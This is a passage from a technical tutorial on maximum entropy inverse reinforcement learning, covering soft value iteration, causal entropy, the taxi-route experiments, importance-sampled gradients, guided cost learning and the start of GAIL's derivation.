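$$Z_t(s,a)=e^{r(s,a)}\,Z_{t+1}(s'),\qquad Z_t(s)=\sum_a Z_t(s,a),\qquad \pi_t(a\mid s)=\frac{Z_t(s,a)}{Z_t(s)}.$$

If we multiply the action probabilities along a trajectory, every intermediate $Z$ cancels and $e^{\text{return}}/Z_0(s_0)$ remains, as required. At the fork in the three-route example, the road towards routes 1 and 2 has twice the $Z$ of route 3, so the policy takes it with probability $2/3$.

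The forward pass computes the visits. It starts from $D_0(s)=p_0(s)$ and spreads the probability through the dynamics:

$$D_{t+1}(s')=\sum_{s,a} D_t(s)\,\pi_t(a\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a),\qquad \rho_w(s,a)=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} D_t(s)\,\pi_t(a\mid s).$$

The forward step printed in the 2008 paper has the state indices reversed, so it computes a state's new count from its successors instead of its predecessors. Suppose state A always leads to state B, B always leads to itself, and the agent starts in A. After one step, the count should be 0 for A and 1 for B, but the printed formula gives 0 for both.

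For each reward update, the two passes take on the order of $H|S|^2|A|$ operations when any state can follow any other, where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. This falls to $H|S||A|$ when each action has a single outcome. Ziebart and colleagues modelled the roads around Pittsburgh with over 300,000 segments as states and 900,000 possible moves between them. With a horizon of $H = 100$ steps, a pass over that network processes about 90 million moves. Each destination requires its own backward pass because a trip ends there.

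When trips have no fixed length, $Z$ can be infinite even if every reward is negative. For example, if a junction has two loops back to itself, each with reward −0.5, there are $2^n$ ways to go round $n$ times. Each contributes $e^{-0.5n}$ to $Z$, and the sum over $n$ diverges because $2e^{-0.5}\approx1.21$ exceeds 1. Ziebart and colleagues note that the best-fitting reward weights give a finite sum if all the recorded trips end, but poor guesses during fitting may not. Their algorithm uses a large fixed horizon as an approximation.

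### Predicting taxi routes

Ziebart and colleagues used recordings from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles over 12 weeks. They split the recordings into about 13,000 trips and discarded roughly 30% as too short, too circular or too noisy. They trained on a fifth of the remaining trips and tested on 7,403. The reward was linear in 22 features, such as miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. To save time and avoid loops, they compared each recorded route only with a smaller set of reasonably good routes.

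| Method | Distance shared with the driver's route | Trips at least 90% matched |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route by expected travel time | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Action-based model, most likely route | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Action-based model, route with the highest learned reward | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Maximum entropy is ahead of the action-based model by only one or two percentage points, though the differences are statistically significant. The two models differ more in the probabilities they assign to drivers' routes. The average log-probability was −6.85 under maximum entropy and −7.91 under the action-based model, so a typical route was almost three times as likely under maximum entropy. Maximum margin planning returns a single route, so it has no probabilities to compare.

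Given the first part of a trip, we can also use the model's path probabilities to compute how likely the driver is to be heading for each of several destinations, which takes only Bayes' theorem and a few partition functions. Ziebart and colleagues suggested that a car could use such predictions to warn of traffic ahead without asking the driver for the destination.

### The flaw when outcomes are random

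For random transitions, the 2008 method multiplies each trajectory's weight by the probabilities of its transitions:

$$P(\tau)\approx\frac{e^{w^\top\phi(\tau)}}{Z(w)}\prod_t P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t),\qquad Z_t(s,a)=e^{r(s,a)}\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,Z_{t+1}(s').$$

Ziebart and colleagues presented this as an approximation for cases where the randomness has little effect on behaviour. When it has a larger effect, the formula assigns a risky action more probability than a safe one with the same expected reward.

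Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 1, and a risky action gives 0 or 2 with equal probability. Both give 1 on average. The safe action has $Z=e^1\approx2.72$, and the risky one has $Z=\tfrac12e^0+\tfrac12e^2\approx4.19$, so the policy takes the risky action $4.19/(4.19+2.72)=61\%$ of the time. If an expert chose each action half the time, the method could match that only by adding about 0.43 to the safe action's reward.

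The trajectory formula treats luck as something the agent can partly choose. In the example, it gives probability 53% to taking the risky action and winning, and 7% to taking it and losing. No policy can produce those frequencies, because the two outcomes are equally likely in reality. Gleave and Toyer write that the agent in this model can get the outcome it wants at a "log cost". Their example, simplified from Ziebart's thesis, has a long but certain path to a reward of 1 and a shortcut that leads with equal chance to the same reward or to a loss of 100. The bad outcome adds a negligible term to the sum, proportional to $e^{-100}$, so raising the loss to 1,000 would make practically no difference. If discounting reduces the value of the safe path enough, the formula favours the shortcut, even though its expected return is about −50.

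### Maximum causal entropy

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, repaired the method by changing which entropy it maximises. The entropy of whole trajectories includes the randomness of the environment, and so rewards actions with uncertain outcomes. Causal entropy counts only the randomness of the agent's choices, each given what the agent knows at the time:

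$$H(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[-\sum_t\gamma^t\log\pi_t(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

We again maximise this subject to matched feature expectations. With multipliers $w$, the Lagrangian is

$$\Lambda(\pi,w)=H(\pi)+w^\top\big(\mu(\pi)-\mu_E\big).$$

For fixed $w$, the term $w^\top\mu_E$ is constant, so the best policy maximises the expected reward plus an entropy bonus. This is the soft-optimal policy for the reward $w^\top\phi$. The derivative with respect to $w$ is $\mu(\pi)-\mu_E$, and minimising over $w$ gives the usual reward update.

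To find the soft-optimal policy, consider the last step. In each state, we choose probabilities that maximise $\sum_a\pi(a)\,(Q(a)-\log\pi(a))$, where $Q(a)$ is the reward of action $a$. The solution is $\pi(a)\propto e^{Q(a)}$, and the maximum value is $\log\sum_a e^{Q(a)}$. Repeating the argument one step earlier, and so on, gives soft value iteration:

$$Q_t(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V_{t+1}(s')\big],\qquad V_t(s)=\log\sum_a e^{Q_t(s,a)},\qquad \pi_t(a\mid s)=e^{Q_t(s,a)-V_t(s)}.$$

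Ordinary value iteration is the same except that it takes the maximum over actions where this takes the logarithm of a sum of exponentials.

The new recursion differs from the 2008 one only in how it averages over next states. Since $V=\log Z$, the older recursion used $\log\mathbb{E}[e^{V}]$, and the new one uses $\mathbb{E}[V]$. The first is never smaller than the second, and the gap is about half the variance of $V$ when that variance is small, so among actions with the same expected value, the older method favored those with more uncertain outcomes. In the example, both actions now have $Q=1$, so the policy takes each half the time. With deterministic transitions, each action has only one possible next state, so the two methods coincide.

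Gleave and Toyer note that the constrained problem is generally not convex in the action probabilities, because the feature expectations contain products of these probabilities from different steps. The problem is convex when written in terms of visitation frequencies, since the flow equations are linear and causal entropy is concave in the frequencies.

In a two-morning version of the earlier houseplant example, without discounting, the guessed reward is 1 for moist soil and −0.5 for watering. On the second morning, the soft values are $V(\text{moist})=\log(e^1+e^{0.5})\approx1.47$ and $V(\text{dry})=\log(e^0+e^{-0.5})\approx0.47$, and the learner waters with probability 0.38 in either state. On the first morning, the soil is moist. Skipping has $Q=1+\tfrac12(1.47+0.47)=1.97$ and watering has $Q=0.5+1.47=1.97$, so the learner waters half the time. (The 2008 recursion would give 2.09 for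 skipping, because the soil might stay moist, and the learner would water only 47% of the time.) The forward pass then gives a probability of $\tfrac12+\tfrac12\times\tfrac12=0.75$ that the soil is moist on the second morning.

| Expected visits | Moist, skip | Moist, water | Dry, skip | Dry, water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner, first morning | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Learner, second morning | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
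| Learner, total | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Expert, total | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The expert waters only on the first morning, giving two moist mornings and one watering. The learner averages 1.75 moist mornings and 0.88 waterings. With a step size of 1, the reward for moist soil rises from 1 to 1.25, and the penalty for watering falls from 0.5 to 0.38. In the next round, the learner waters 56% of the time on the first morning. It also waters slightly more often than before on the second morning, when the expert never does, because a single weight covers both mornings. Later rounds correct this by raising the penalty again.

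Ziebart and colleagues tested the causal version on a simulated helicopter with random disturbances. They generated five flights of 100 steps by adding noise to the actions of a hovering controller, then compared the rewards that different methods learned from these flights. Maximum margin planning did poorly because no reward of the permitted form made the noisy flights optimal. The optimal controller for the reward learned by the causal entropy method scored at least as well under the true reward as the demonstrations did, and often better. Soft value iteration had a closed-form solution in this test because the dynamics were linear and the reward was quadratic.

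The 2010 paper's forward step also contains a misprint, with an action's probability where the transition probability of the next state belongs.

### Inexact visits in existing implementations

A less obvious problem with the 2008 method is that its backward pass uses the trajectory formula, which favours lucky outcomes, while its forward pass spreads probability through the true dynamics. In the safe and risky example, the forward pass puts the learner in the winning state 30% of the time (half of 61%), while the formula gives 53%. As a result, the difference between expert and learner visits is not the gradient of the likelihood that the method is supposed to maximise.

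*Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) finds that existing algorithms and implementations, including the 2008 forward step and a corrected version from 2010, compute these visits only approximately. The paper gives an exact algorithm for the trajectory formula, which handles recordings of different lengths and takes on the order of $|S|^2|A|L$ operations, where $L$ is the length of the longest recording. On FrozenLake, a small grid world with slippery ice, the exact visits led to better rewards than the approximate ones. The algorithm was also fast enough for a large set of taxi trips in Porto.

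The same paper derives the trajectory formula without assuming that randomness matters little. It replaces maximising entropy with minimising how far the learner's trajectory distribution is from a reference distribution that already includes the dynamics, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

Even when computed exactly, the trajectory formula can be a poor description of an agent in a random world. Suppose the reward in the safe and risky example is $w$ times the payment, with $w$ unknown. Every policy earns 1 on average, so the recordings contain no information about $w$, and the causal version correctly leaves it undetermined. Under the trajectory formula, the expected payment rises with $w$ and equals 1 only at $w=0$, so with enough recordings the estimate of $w$ approaches 0, which would mean that the expert doesn't care about money. Causal entropy is the safer choice when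 transitions are strongly random, but the two models hardly differ on road networks and other nearly deterministic problems.

### Neural network rewards and Google Maps

None of the calculations above requires a linear reward. If a neural network with parameters $\theta$ produces the reward, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta L=\sum_{s,a}\big(\rho_E(s,a)-\rho_\theta(s,a)\big)\,\nabla_\theta r_\theta(s,a).$$

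The two passes stay the same, and backpropagation carries the difference in visits into the network as the error signal. Gleave and Toyer count this deep version among the first extensions of the maximum entropy method. Its developers used fully convolutional networks, which turn a map of features into a map of rewards of the same size. One of their test problems was a grid where the reward depended on the exact number of blue cells nearby, so one more blue cell could turn a reward into a penalty, which a weighted sum of cell colours cannot express.

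With the network, the likelihood is no longer concave in the parameters, and the learner is no longer guaranteed to match a fixed set of feature expectations. Gleave and Toyer say that the method still seems to work well in practice.

Planning with known dynamics has scaled to route recommendation in Google Maps, where the road network has hundreds of millions of states, a thousand times as many as the Pittsburgh model. The largest reward model had about 360 million parameters. Google's researchers made the problem manageable by compressing the road graph, splitting the world into geographical regions, and starting the backward pass from a better guess. The better guess helps because, when transitions are deterministic, each backward step multiplies the vector of $Z$ values by the same matrix. This is how the power method finds a matrix's dominant eigenvector, and it takes fewer steps when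 it starts close to the answer.

They also combined the soft-optimal policy, which is robust but slow to compute, with a shortest-path planner, which is fast but returns only one route. Their method uses a soft policy for a limited number of steps and the planner for the rest of the trip. With zero soft steps, the method resembles maximum margin planning, and with no limit on soft steps, it becomes maximum entropy IRL.

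Routes from the learned reward matched drivers' choices 16% to 24% more often than those from the previous approach, depending on the type of vehicle. The improvement ranged from 3% in Sydney to 43% in Kyoto. The result is strong evidence that the loop can run at a very large scale when an accurate dynamics model already exists. A road map is an almost perfect model because a driver who turns left reliably ends up on the road to the left, but there is no such model for a robot arm handling unfamiliar objects.

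### Likelihood, min-max and the number of recordings

So far, maximising the likelihood and matching feature expectations have led to the same update. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out when this holds for a finite set of recordings. They compare two losses for a finite horizon without discounting. Let $\beta$ be the size of the entropy bonus, $\pi_r$ the soft-optimal policy for reward $r$, and $\hat{\mathbb{E}}$ the average over the recordings. The min-max loss measures how far the recordings fall short of the best achievable value, and the likelihood loss measures how surprising the expert's actions are:

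$$L_{\text{MM}}(r)=\max_\pi\big[J(\pi,r)+\beta H(\pi)\big]-\hat{\mathbb{E}}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

$$L_{\text{ML}}(r)=-\hat{\mathbb{E}}\Big[\sum_t\log\pi_r(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that $\beta L_{\text{ML}}$ equals $L_{\text{MM}}$ plus a correction for randomness in the transitions and starting state. At each step, the correction is the soft value of the actual next state minus the expected soft value of the next state. The starting state adds a similar term. If the transitions and the starting state are deterministic, the correction is zero and the losses are equivalent. With random transitions, the correction averages to zero over infinitely many recordings but not over a finite number.

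The min-max loss is always convex in the reward $r$. For any fixed policy, the return plus the bonus is a linear function of $r$ plus a constant. The maximum of such functions is convex, and it stays convex after subtracting the recorded reward, which is linear in $r$. The likelihood loss may not be convex because its correction subtracts an average of soft values. Soft values are convex in $r$, so subtracting them adds a concave term, and the resulting loss can have several local minima.

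In exchange for convexity, the min-max loss treats the expert's luck as evidence about the reward. In the earlier example of the safe and risky actions, with reward $w$ times the payment and $\beta=1$, an expert might happen to win more often than usual, so that the recorded payments average 1.2. The min-max loss is then $\log2+w(1-1.2)$, which decreases without bound as $w$ grows. The likelihood loss is $\log2$ for every $w$, which is correct because the choices contain no information about $w$. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour rule out this extreme case by assuming that every change in $w$ changes behaviour. In less extreme cases, randomness can still make the min-max estimate less precise, and they leave open whether any method for random transitions can be both statistically optimal and practical to compute.

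Their main result is a bound on how fast the error shrinks as the number $n$ of recorded trajectories grows. For linear rewards, earlier work bounded the excess risk, which is how much worse the learned reward scores than the best reward in the class, by a multiple of $1/\sqrt n$. The new bound is proportional to $1/n$, so cutting it to a tenth takes about ten times as many trajectories instead of a hundred times as many. Up to the factor $\beta$, the excess risk equals the excess Kullback–Leibler divergence between the expert's and the learner's trajectory distributions. The squared error in the reward weights shrinks at the same rate if directions with more influence on behaviour count for more.

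The bound holds even if no reward in the class explains the expert perfectly, and the expert does not have to visit every state. It requires enough recordings, and its constant grows as the entropy bonus gets smaller. When transitions are deterministic and some reward in the class explains the expert, no estimator can reduce the error in the weights faster than $1/n$, so the rate is essentially the best possible. The work is theoretical and includes no experiments.

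Knowing the dynamics does not in itself give a better error rate than behavioural cloning. Foster and colleagues had already proved an error of order $d/n$ for cloning when the logarithm of the policy is linear in $d$ features, up to normalisation, and the new bound has the same form for a reward with $d$ features and deterministic transitions. The advantage depends on whether the reward or the policy is simpler to describe. A driver's preferences may take only 22 numbers to describe, while a table of what the driver does at every junction for every destination takes millions. If the policy is simple and no reward in the class produces it, cloning is the better choice.

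## Unknown dynamics: estimating the gradient from weighted samples

Without transition probabilities, we cannot run the forward and backward passes. We can still compute the expert's term in the gradient, $\mu_E$, from the recordings, but the learner's term is an average over trajectories whose probabilities we cannot compute. Importance sampling estimates this average from rollouts of some other policy. It weights each rollout in proportion to the ratio of its probability under the distribution we want to its probability under the policy that produced it.

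### Why the transition probabilities cancel

The probability that a policy produces a trajectory $\tau$ has one factor from the environment and one from the policy:

$$D(\tau)=p_0(s_0)\prod_t P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t),\qquad \pi(\tau)=\prod_t \pi(a_t\mid s_t).$$

The 2008 trajectory formula sets $P_w(\tau)=D(\tau)\,e^{w^\top\phi(\tau)}/Z(w)$, where the partition function $Z(w)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. If we collect rollouts with a sampling policy $\pi$, each one needs the weight

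$$\frac{P_w(\tau)}{D(\tau)\,\pi(\tau)}=\frac{D(\tau)\,e^{w^\top\phi(\tau)}}{Z(w)\,D(\tau)\,\pi(\tau)}=\frac{e^{w^\top\phi(\tau)}}{Z(w)\,\pi(\tau)}.$$

The unknown factor $D(\tau)$ cancels. We chose the sampling policy, so we know $\pi(\tau)$. We don't know $Z(w)$, but it is the same for every trajectory, and dividing by the sum of the weights removes it:

$$\hat\mu(w)=\frac{\sum_j v_j\,\phi(\tau_j)}{\sum_j v_j},\qquad v_j=\frac{e^{w^\top\phi(\tau_j)}}{\pi(\tau_j)}.$$

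The reward update then follows $\mu_E-\hat\mu(w)$. The dynamics still affect the result, but only through which rollouts occur.

In the earlier example, the choice is between a safe payment of 1 and a risky payment of 0 or 2. If a sampling policy picks each action half the time, four rollouts might give safe, safe, win and lose. If the reward equals the payment, their weights are proportional to $e$, $e$, $e^2$ and 1. The winning rollout gets 53% of the total weight and the losing one gets 7%. The exact formula gave the same figures, but this calculation didn't use the probability of winning.

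The estimate also has the formula's bias towards lucky outcomes, so the weighted average payment is 1.46 instead of 1. We could avoid this by weighting each rollout by $\pi_w(\tau)/\pi(\tau)$, where $\pi_w$ is the soft-optimal policy, but we would have to solve the inner problem first.

### Relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning

Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011), in *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built a model-free method on this cancellation. They start from a baseline policy, whose trajectories have distribution $Q(\tau)=D(\tau)\,U(\tau)$, where $U(\tau)$ is the product of the baseline's action probabilities. They then look for the distribution closest to $Q$ that roughly matches the expert:

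$$\min_P \sum_\tau P(\tau)\log\frac{P(\tau)}{Q(\tau)}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Big|\sum_\tau P(\tau)\,\phi_i(\tau)-\mu_{E,i}\Big|\le\varepsilon_i .$$

The solution is $P(\tau)\propto Q(\tau)\,e^{w^\top\phi(\tau)}$, so each sample's weight gains a factor of $U(\tau)$. Hoeffding's inequality gives the tolerances $\varepsilon_i$, which act as a penalty of $\sum_i\varepsilon_i|w_i|$ on the reward weights. The method estimates every gradient from rollouts of a fixed policy, so it does not train a policy while fitting the reward.

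Boularias and colleagues compared it with a maximum entropy method that used a learned dynamics model. To test only the rewards, they used the true dynamics to compute the optimal policy for each. On a simulated racetrack with 5,100 states and ten demonstrations, both methods learned nearly the expert's reward. The dynamics model was easy to learn there because the model-based method was given the possible next states and had to learn only how often actions succeed.

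The results differed on a 50-by-50 grid, where moves failed 30% of the time and trajectories could start anywhere. The model-based method did not learn the high reward at the goal, which Boularias and colleagues attribute to an inaccurate learned model. The relative entropy method recovered a reward similar to the expert's from ten demonstrations and ten random rollouts.

Ten rollouts may have been enough only because a random walk of 100 steps seldom reaches the goal's corner of such a grid. If the expert's trajectories contain a feature that no sampled trajectory does, the estimated learner count for that feature is zero whatever its weight, so every update raises the weight. The goal therefore gets a high reward, as it should, but the size of the reward is arbitrary.

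Boularias and colleagues also ran a harder test on ball-in-a-cup, a children's game in which the player swings a ball on a string into a cup. The reward had 290 features, and the demonstrations were ten recorded human movements. With 1,000 sampled trajectories, policies trained on the learned reward caught the ball every time in simulation. The policy search started from slightly perturbed versions of other human recordings, so it only had to improve movements that were already nearly correct.

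### Sampling around each demonstration

Random rollouts are mostly useless for a robot arm with many joints. Path-integral methods, named after a control technique that finds good actions by averaging over noisy trajectories, instead add small disturbances to the demonstrations. *Learning Objective Functions for Manipulation* (Kalakrishnan, Pastor and colleagues, 2013) used this idea to learn rewards for choosing between arm postures and for planning grasping motions. The method assumes only that each demonstration is better than nearby alternatives, which is much weaker than assuming it is the best possible motion.

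Mainprice, Hayne and Berenson (2015), in *Predicting Human Reaching Motion in Collaborative Tasks Using Inverse Optimal Control*, write out the objective. In terms of reward, it is

$$\max_w \sum_i \log\frac{e^{w^\top\phi(\tau_i)}}{\sum_{k} e^{w^\top\phi(\tau_{i,k})}},$$

where the $\tau_{i,k}$ are smooth random variations on demonstration $\tau_i$. The problem is convex, and Kalakrishnan and colleagues add a penalty on the absolute values of the weights so that most features drop out. Mainprice and colleagues recorded two people working side by side at a table and learned a reward for the movements of a human model with 23 degrees of freedom. Seven recorded reaches were enough to predict similar reaches better than their baselines did, though they call the results preliminary.

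The formula does not divide by the sampling probability. An unweighted average of $e^{r(\tau)}$ over samples from a distribution $q$ estimates the normaliser of $q(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)}$, so the fitted reward accounts for only the part of the expert's behaviour that the sampler does not already reproduce. Suppose an expert's sideways position on a road has variance 1 and the samples have variance 2. The fitted reward then corresponds to a variance of 2, so a soft-optimal learner trained on it will have twice the expert's variance. If the samples also have variance 1, the fitted reward is flat.

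Finn, Levine and Abbeel (*Guided Cost Learning*, 2016) found this effect in a test with a simulated point mass and 40 demonstrations from known distributions. Without the importance weights, the learner recovered roughly the right average path but with far too much variance. With them, it came close to the true distribution.

### When a few samples carry all the weight

Even with correct weights, the estimate is poor if the sampler misses the trajectories that carry most of the weight. Suppose there are 1,000 trajectories, the sampler picks each with equal probability, and ten of them carry nearly all the weight. On average, 100 samples include one high-weight trajectory. The probability that they include none is $0.99^{100}\approx37\%$, in which case the estimate is an average over trajectories that carry almost no weight. The probability that they include exactly one is also about 37%,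 and that one sample then determines nearly the whole estimate.

A thousand samples would solve this particular problem, but the number needed can grow exponentially with the length of the task. If a random policy chooses a sensible action half the time at each of 20 steps, only about one rollout in a million is sensible throughout. The number needed also grows with the spread in total reward. If the total reward of the samples is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the sampler gives all trajectories equal probability, a standard approximation is that $n$ weighted samples are worth about $n e^{-\sigma^2}$ independent samples from the target distribution. Under this approximation, 10,000 samples are worth about 3,700 when $\sigma=1$ and about one when $\sigma=3$. Since the reward weights usually start small and grow during training, the estimate tends to get worse as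 the reward becomes more informative.

Samples close to the demonstrations avoid some of this waste, but they may never include an informative mistake. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Spaces with Path Integrals* (Aghasadeghi and Bretl, 2011) therefore starts with 50 variations on a demonstration and, in each round, adds the best trajectory for the current reward. In a simulation of a point mass, the reward improved over the rounds. However, the method is not model-free, because its formula for a trajectory's reward contains the system's passive dynamics.

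Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti (2025), in *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations*, compared three ways of choosing samples for a simulated seven-joint arm that had to reach a target between obstacles. An early path-integral method used a fixed set of 20 noisy variations on the demonstration, and its learned reward left the arm almost motionless. Aghasadeghi and Bretl's method succeeded with 55 trajectories. The paper's new method used 14, all produced by an optimal control solver for successive reward estimates. The true penalty was 7.6 for the demonstration, 8.6 for the new method, 8.9 for Aghasadeghi and Bretl's method and 323 for the path-integral method.

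Mehrdad and colleagues attribute the failure with fixed samples to two opposing features, one rewarding progress to the target and the other rewarding small joint movements. Early samples from their own method went straight through the obstacles, and adding local noise to a good path would not produce such samples. But the solver needs a dynamics model, so the method cannot be used when the dynamics are unknown.

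### Guided cost learning

Finn and colleagues kept the importance weights but also improved the sampler. The ideal sampler draws trajectories in proportion to their contribution to the partition function, because every sample then has the same importance weight. With deterministic dynamics, this sampler is the soft-optimal policy for the current reward. We can't compute that policy before knowing the reward, so guided cost learning improves the two together.

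In terms of reward, the method maximises

$$L(\theta)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N r_\theta(\tau_i)-\log\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^M\frac{e^{r_\theta(\tau_j)}}{q(\tau_j)},$$

where the $\tau_i$ are demonstrations, the $\tau_j$ are samples from $q$, and $r_\theta$ can be a neural network. The second term estimates $\log Z$. Finn and colleagues leave the dynamics out of the expert's trajectory distribution. If we include them, they cancel as before, and $q(\tau)$ reduces to the sampler's action probabilities. With $v_j=e^{r_\theta(\tau_j)}/q(\tau_j)$, the gradient is

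$$\nabla L(\theta)=\frac1N\sum_i\nabla r_\theta(\tau_i)-\sum_j\frac{v_j}{\sum_k v_k}\nabla r_\theta(\tau_j).$$

Each round has four steps:

1. Run the current controller to collect a few new rollouts (five in the simulated tests).
2. Add them to the rollouts from all earlier rounds.
3. Update the reward network on random batches of demonstrations and rollouts.
4. Improve the controller a little for the new reward, using the newest rollouts.

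Earlier methods solved the inner problem almost completely before each reward update. Guided cost learning puts the reward update inside the policy search, so the rollouts that improve the controller also train the reward.

To improve the controller that generates its samples, guided cost learning fits a linear model of the dynamics at each time step, $s_{t+1}\approx A_t s_t+B_t a_t+c_t$, by regression on the newest rollouts. A rough model fitted to all the data so far serves as a prior, which reduces the number of rollouts needed. A standard method for linear systems then computes a better controller, with a bonus for randomness in the objective. Because the fitted dynamics hold only near the current trajectories, the method limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new trajectory distributions. This limit also keeps the controller from fitting a poor early reward too closely.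 The method is therefore model-free only in how it learns the reward.

**The mixture weights.** The stored rollouts come from $k$ different controllers. If we divided by the probability under the controller that happened to produce each one, a rare rollout could dominate the estimate. Finn and colleagues divide by the average over all the controllers instead:

$$v_j=\frac{e^{r_\theta(\tau_j)}}{\frac1k\sum_{\kappa=1}^k q_\kappa(\tau_j)}.$$

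Suppose one controller produces a trajectory with probability 0.001 and another produces it with probability 0.1. If the trajectory came from the first controller, the simple rule would multiply its weight by 1,000. The mixture rule would multiply its weight by about 20, whichever controller it came from.

With small batches, the objective can grow without limit, because the network can raise the reward of the demonstrations without affecting any sample in the second term. The same problem occurs with a feature that no sample contains. Finn and colleagues therefore add the demonstrations to the samples, so raising their reward also raises the estimate of $\log Z$. Computing the weights requires the demonstrations' unknown probabilities, which Finn and colleagues approximate by fitting a Gaussian distribution to the demonstrations. In the point-mass test, this approximation increased the divergence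 from the true distribution, summed over 100 steps, only from 231 to 273.

The logarithm of a sum also makes it hard to learn from one demonstration at a time, because the term does not split into separate contributions. *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ghanem, Howell and colleagues, 2025) replaces the objective with a bound that compares the average rewards of demonstrations and samples, without importance weights. This allows the method to update the reward after each new observation, with second-order steps like those of a Kalman filter. The bound holds only if rewards and sampling probabilities stay within fixed limits, and it loosens as those limits widen. Ghanem and colleagues report better results than several leading methods on benchmark tasks.

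**The two regularisers.** A network with thousands of parameters can explain a few dozen demonstrations in many ways. Finn and colleagues add two penalties, which for a reward that depends on the state are

$$\sum_t\big[r(s_{t+1})-2r(s_t)+r(s_{t-1})\big]^2\quad\text{and}\quad\sum_t\big[\max(0,\;r(s_{t-1})-r(s_t)-1)\big]^2 .$$

The first penalty discourages sudden changes in how fast the reward rises or falls along a trajectory. The second applies only to demonstrations and encourages the reward to rise as the expert approaches the goal. Finn and colleagues intend the reward to strictly increase, but the printed formula allows it to drop by up to 1 per step. The first penalty helped in every setting they tested, and without it a simulated arm failed to insert a peg into a hole. The second helped in three of four settings.

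### Placing dishes and pouring almonds

In simulation, guided cost learning handled harder tasks than relative entropy and path-integral methods, even after Finn and colleagues gave those methods neural network rewards. Adding samples generally did not help the older methods, because every sample came from the same distribution. These results are good evidence that the adaptive sampler matters, at least on these tasks.

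Finn and colleagues then tested the method on a PR2, a research robot with two arms. In one task, the robot had to place a plate gently in a particular slot of a dish rack. In the other, it had to pour almonds into a cup that it could locate only by camera. People demonstrated each task 20 to 30 times by moving the robot's arm. Finn and colleagues had tried to design a reward for the dish task by hand, but the robot moved so aggressively that it cracked a plate.

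| Task and type of reward | Relative entropy | Guided cost learning, policy trained with the reward | Guided cost learning, new policy trained on the finished reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dish, neural network | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring, neural network | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |
| Pouring, simple quadratic | 0% | 0% | not reported |

The pouring figures, such as 84.7%, are the percentage of almonds that ended up in the target cup, averaged over two cup positions, not the percentage of attempts that succeeded. The relative entropy method used at least as many samples to learn its reward as guided cost learning did, so its poor results were not due to having fewer samples. The failure of the quadratic reward suggests that pouring also needed a more flexible reward function.

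The learned reward for placing dishes was good enough to train new policies for other slots. For pouring, the policy trained alongside the reward did well, but a new policy trained from scratch on the finished reward got only 34% of the almonds into the cup. Finn and colleagues infer that the learned reward explains the demonstrations only locally. Its training samples came from near the controller's own path, so the reward elsewhere was largely extrapolation. A new policy may find high reward in those regions, and the reward is no longer corrected after training ends. If reward learning continues, the policy's rollouts become samples, and the next update can lower their reward.

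They also suggest that practising with a new cup position gives the algorithm information the demonstrations lack, such as which differences between attempts separate success from failure. For difficult tasks, they recommend learning the reward and policy together for each new situation, then keeping the policy and discarding the reward. They propose training on many situations in turn until the reward works more widely, but they did not test this. In 2016, the method could teach a robot to pour but had not found a reward that reliably worked in new cup positions.

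## Unknown dynamics: learning the reward as a classifier

If we plan to keep the policy and discard the reward, as in the pouring task, a classifier can serve as the reward, because the reward only has to mark where the learner's behaviour differs from the expert's during training. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL; Ho and Ermon, 2016) trains a discriminator to separate the expert's state-action pairs from the learner's, and rewards the learner for pairs that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. GAIL needs rollouts, but no dynamics model or importance weights.

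### From a penalty on rewards to a distance between visits

Ho and Ermon started from a more general question. Suppose we infer a reward by maximum causal entropy and then train a policy on it. What policy do we get? They allow any reward function, but add a convex penalty $\psi(r)$ so that a finite set of recordings does not produce an extreme one. In terms of reward, the first step is

$$\tilde r=\arg\min_r\;\psi(r)+\max_\pi\big[J(\pi,r)+H(\pi)\big]-J(\pi_E,r),$$

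and the second step finds the soft-optimal policy for $\tilde r$. They prove that this policy also solves a single problem in which no reward appears:

$$\min_\pi\;\psi^*(\rho_E-\rho_\pi)-H(\pi),\qquad \psi^*(x)=\max_r\Big[\sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,r(s,a)-\psi(r)\Big].$$

The function $\psi^*$ is the convex conjugate of $\psi$. When $x$ is the expert's visits minus the learner's, the sum is how much more the expert earns than the learner under reward $r$. The conjugate is therefore the largest value, over all rewards $r$, of this gap minus the penalty $\psi(r)$.

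With the penalty $\psi(r)=\tfrac12\sum r^2$, for example, the maximum is at $r=x$ and equals $\tfrac12\sum x^2$, half the squared distance between the two sets of visit frequencies. In the two-route example, the courier takes route A on 75% of trips and the untrained learner on 50%, so $x$ is 0.25 on A and −0.25 on B. The best rewards are therefore 0.25 for A and −0.25 for B, and the maximum is 0.0625.

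The proof works because the whole expression is concave in the reward and convex in the visitation frequencies, so the order of the two optimisations does not matter. Inferring the reward first therefore leads to the same policy as minimising the distance directly.

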